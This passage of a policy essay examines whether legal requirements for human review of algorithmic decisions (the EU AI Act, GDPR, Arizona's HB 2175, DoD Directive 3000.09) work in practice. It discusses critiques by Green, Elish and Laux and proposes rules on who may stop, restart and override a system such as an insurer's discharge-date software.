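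That gap is wide for software that recommends targets. A planning tool is not a weapon system, and once a person has chosen the target, the directive's main concern is largely met. The statement that humans kept final authority at Minab could be true even if every reviewer relied on the same outdated record. Other rules apply to the choice of target, including the law of war and US targeting doctrine, but the doctrine reportedly left the check on the underlying intelligence optional.

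| Rule | A person must be present | The person needs authority | Evidence of real review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes, with competence, training and support | None for each decision, though deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| AI Act, biometric rule | Two people, with exceptions | Yes | Each must separately verify the match |
| GDPR after SCHUFA | Someone must be able to intervene where an automated decision is allowed | Yes, since the person affected can contest the result | Courts may look at how closely decisions follow the score |
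| Arizona's HB 2175 | The medical director | Yes | Requires independent judgement but no proof of it |
| Directive 3000.09 | Not for each use of force | Yes, for commanders and operators | Tests of the weapon, not of each judgement |

### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, published in 2022, he examined 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies expect. He also found that by promising this oversight anyway, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or contested algorithms. Officials can answer objections by saying that a human makes the final decision, and they can blame that human when the algorithm fails.

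The evidence for Green's first point is strong in some places, such as Polish job centres, and weaker in others, such as the Allegheny County hotline. His second point is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems governments would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. In Arizona, a proposal to ban a use of AI became a law that requires a doctor to review the result, and insurers can now say that they comply. This may support his second point, but the change could have had other reasons, and the new wording also restrains a director who defers to his own staff.

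In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and the organisation behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, although in Elish's account the human protects the system. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both, operators made mistakes, but the design of the automation had shaped what they could see and do.

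The medical director could easily end up in this position. His signature is on the refusal and the law treats the judgement as his, while the insurer that gave him two minutes appears only in the letterhead. The heading of the earlier Arizona bill included "unprofessional conduct", which suggests that a careless reviewer might have faced professional discipline. That threat might have made directors read more carefully, but it might also have punished them personally for the effects of a caseload that somebody else had set.

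Organisations still have reasons to keep a human reviewer. Hotline workers noticed faulty scores that a fully automated system would have acted on, and a minority of bail judges improved on an algorithm. A person can also hear an explanation that no designer anticipated, which matters to someone contesting a decision even if human review doesn't improve average accuracy. A reviewer who catches only a third of the errors is still useful if she costs little to employ, rarely rejects sound recommendations and doesn't make everyone else careless.

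Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve it. If the agency can't show that, he wants it to reconsider the algorithm rather than automate fully. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, but it is demanding. A small town could not easily run the trial it would need, and it could learn little about its own parking officers from results for hotline workers.

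### Designing for overseers who may fail

Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, shares these doubts about human overseers but concentrates on how institutions should supervise them. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he borrows an idea from democratic theory. Democracies limit officials' terms, divide their powers and let courts review their decisions rather than relying on them to be wise and honest, and people can trust officials more because of it. Laux proposes treating the overseers of AI the same way. His principles include giving reasons, limiting mandates in time and scope, deciding collectively, and being transparent and accountable, including to courts.

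He also distinguishes two kinds of oversight that need different support. In the first, no decision is made until a person acts, as when the director must sign before payment stops. In the second, the decision takes effect unless somebody corrects it, as when the care home has to ask the insurer to reconsider. The director mainly needs time, evidence and a reason to examine the case. The care home manager already has the evidence, but she needs to know that she can object and that someone will answer before the patient leaves.

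For the insurer, a limited mandate could mean that a director's authority to approve refusals expires each year unless he has caught enough planted errors. Collective decisions are riskier because people in the Berlin experiments checked about a quarter less when they shared the job, so two directors should each record a judgement that somebody will later examine individually. Distrust can also backfire if it falls only on people who disagree with the machine, as it did on the Polish counsellors, who had to justify changing the machine's result but not accepting it.

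### Who may stop, and who may restart

The AI Act is the clearest legal starting point for dividing these powers, but it leaves two of the most practical questions open. The middle column of the table lists what the law will require for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. The last column contains only proposals for the payment chain.

| | Required by Articles 14 and 26 | Proposal |
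|---|---|---|
| Who may stop? | Overseers must be able to override an output or halt the system. The deployer must suspend use if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it | The reviewer, the director and the care home manager can each freeze one patient's end date. A named safety officer at the insurer can suspend the software for everyone |
| Who must be told? | On suspension, the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities | Everyone who handled the case, on the same day, with the reason |
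| Who may restart? | Not specified | For one patient, a doctor who did not approve the original date and who has seen the new fact. For the software, the safety officer, after the vendor has shown that the fault is fixed |
| How is a person who overrides in good faith protected? | No specific protection, beyond the general duty to provide "necessary support" | No penalty for a reasoned override that proves wrong, no effect on performance targets, and as much checking of acceptances as of overrides |

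The law requires telling the provider only about a risk or a serious incident, and a single frozen date may not seem to be either. The proposed same-day message would let the vendor notice that six care homes had frozen dates for the same reason in one month.

A rule is needed for restarting a stopped system. Without one, the person who was overruled may switch it back on, or nobody may dare to. The collision-avoidance rule adopted after Überlingen is unusually clear on this point, because under it controllers must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. An insurer could be equally clear by stating who ends a freeze and what that person must read first.

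Allowing the care home to freeze a discharge date creates a conflict of interest, since the home earns money for every extra day. The insurer could limit the freeze to two days and require the manager to name a new, verifiable fact, such as a fall or an infection. The manager could then prevent an unsafe discharge but could not use the freeze to fill beds.

The largest gap is the lack of protection for the person who overrides. EU whistleblower law covers people who report breaches of the AI Act, but a reviewer who overrides a recommendation because she thinks one date is wrong is usually doing her job rather than reporting a breach, so her employer can still mark her down for it. The proposed protection reduces *Co*, what she personally loses if she rejects a sound recommendation, so she no longer has to be nearly certain before she acts. It should not cover every override. The Polish counsellors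 who put homeless people in the lowest profile whatever their score were also overriding the software, and protecting them would have made their decisions harder to correct. Requiring a reason that refers to the individual case would exclude them and still protect a reviewer who wrote, "Patient fell last night; therapy scores are from last week."
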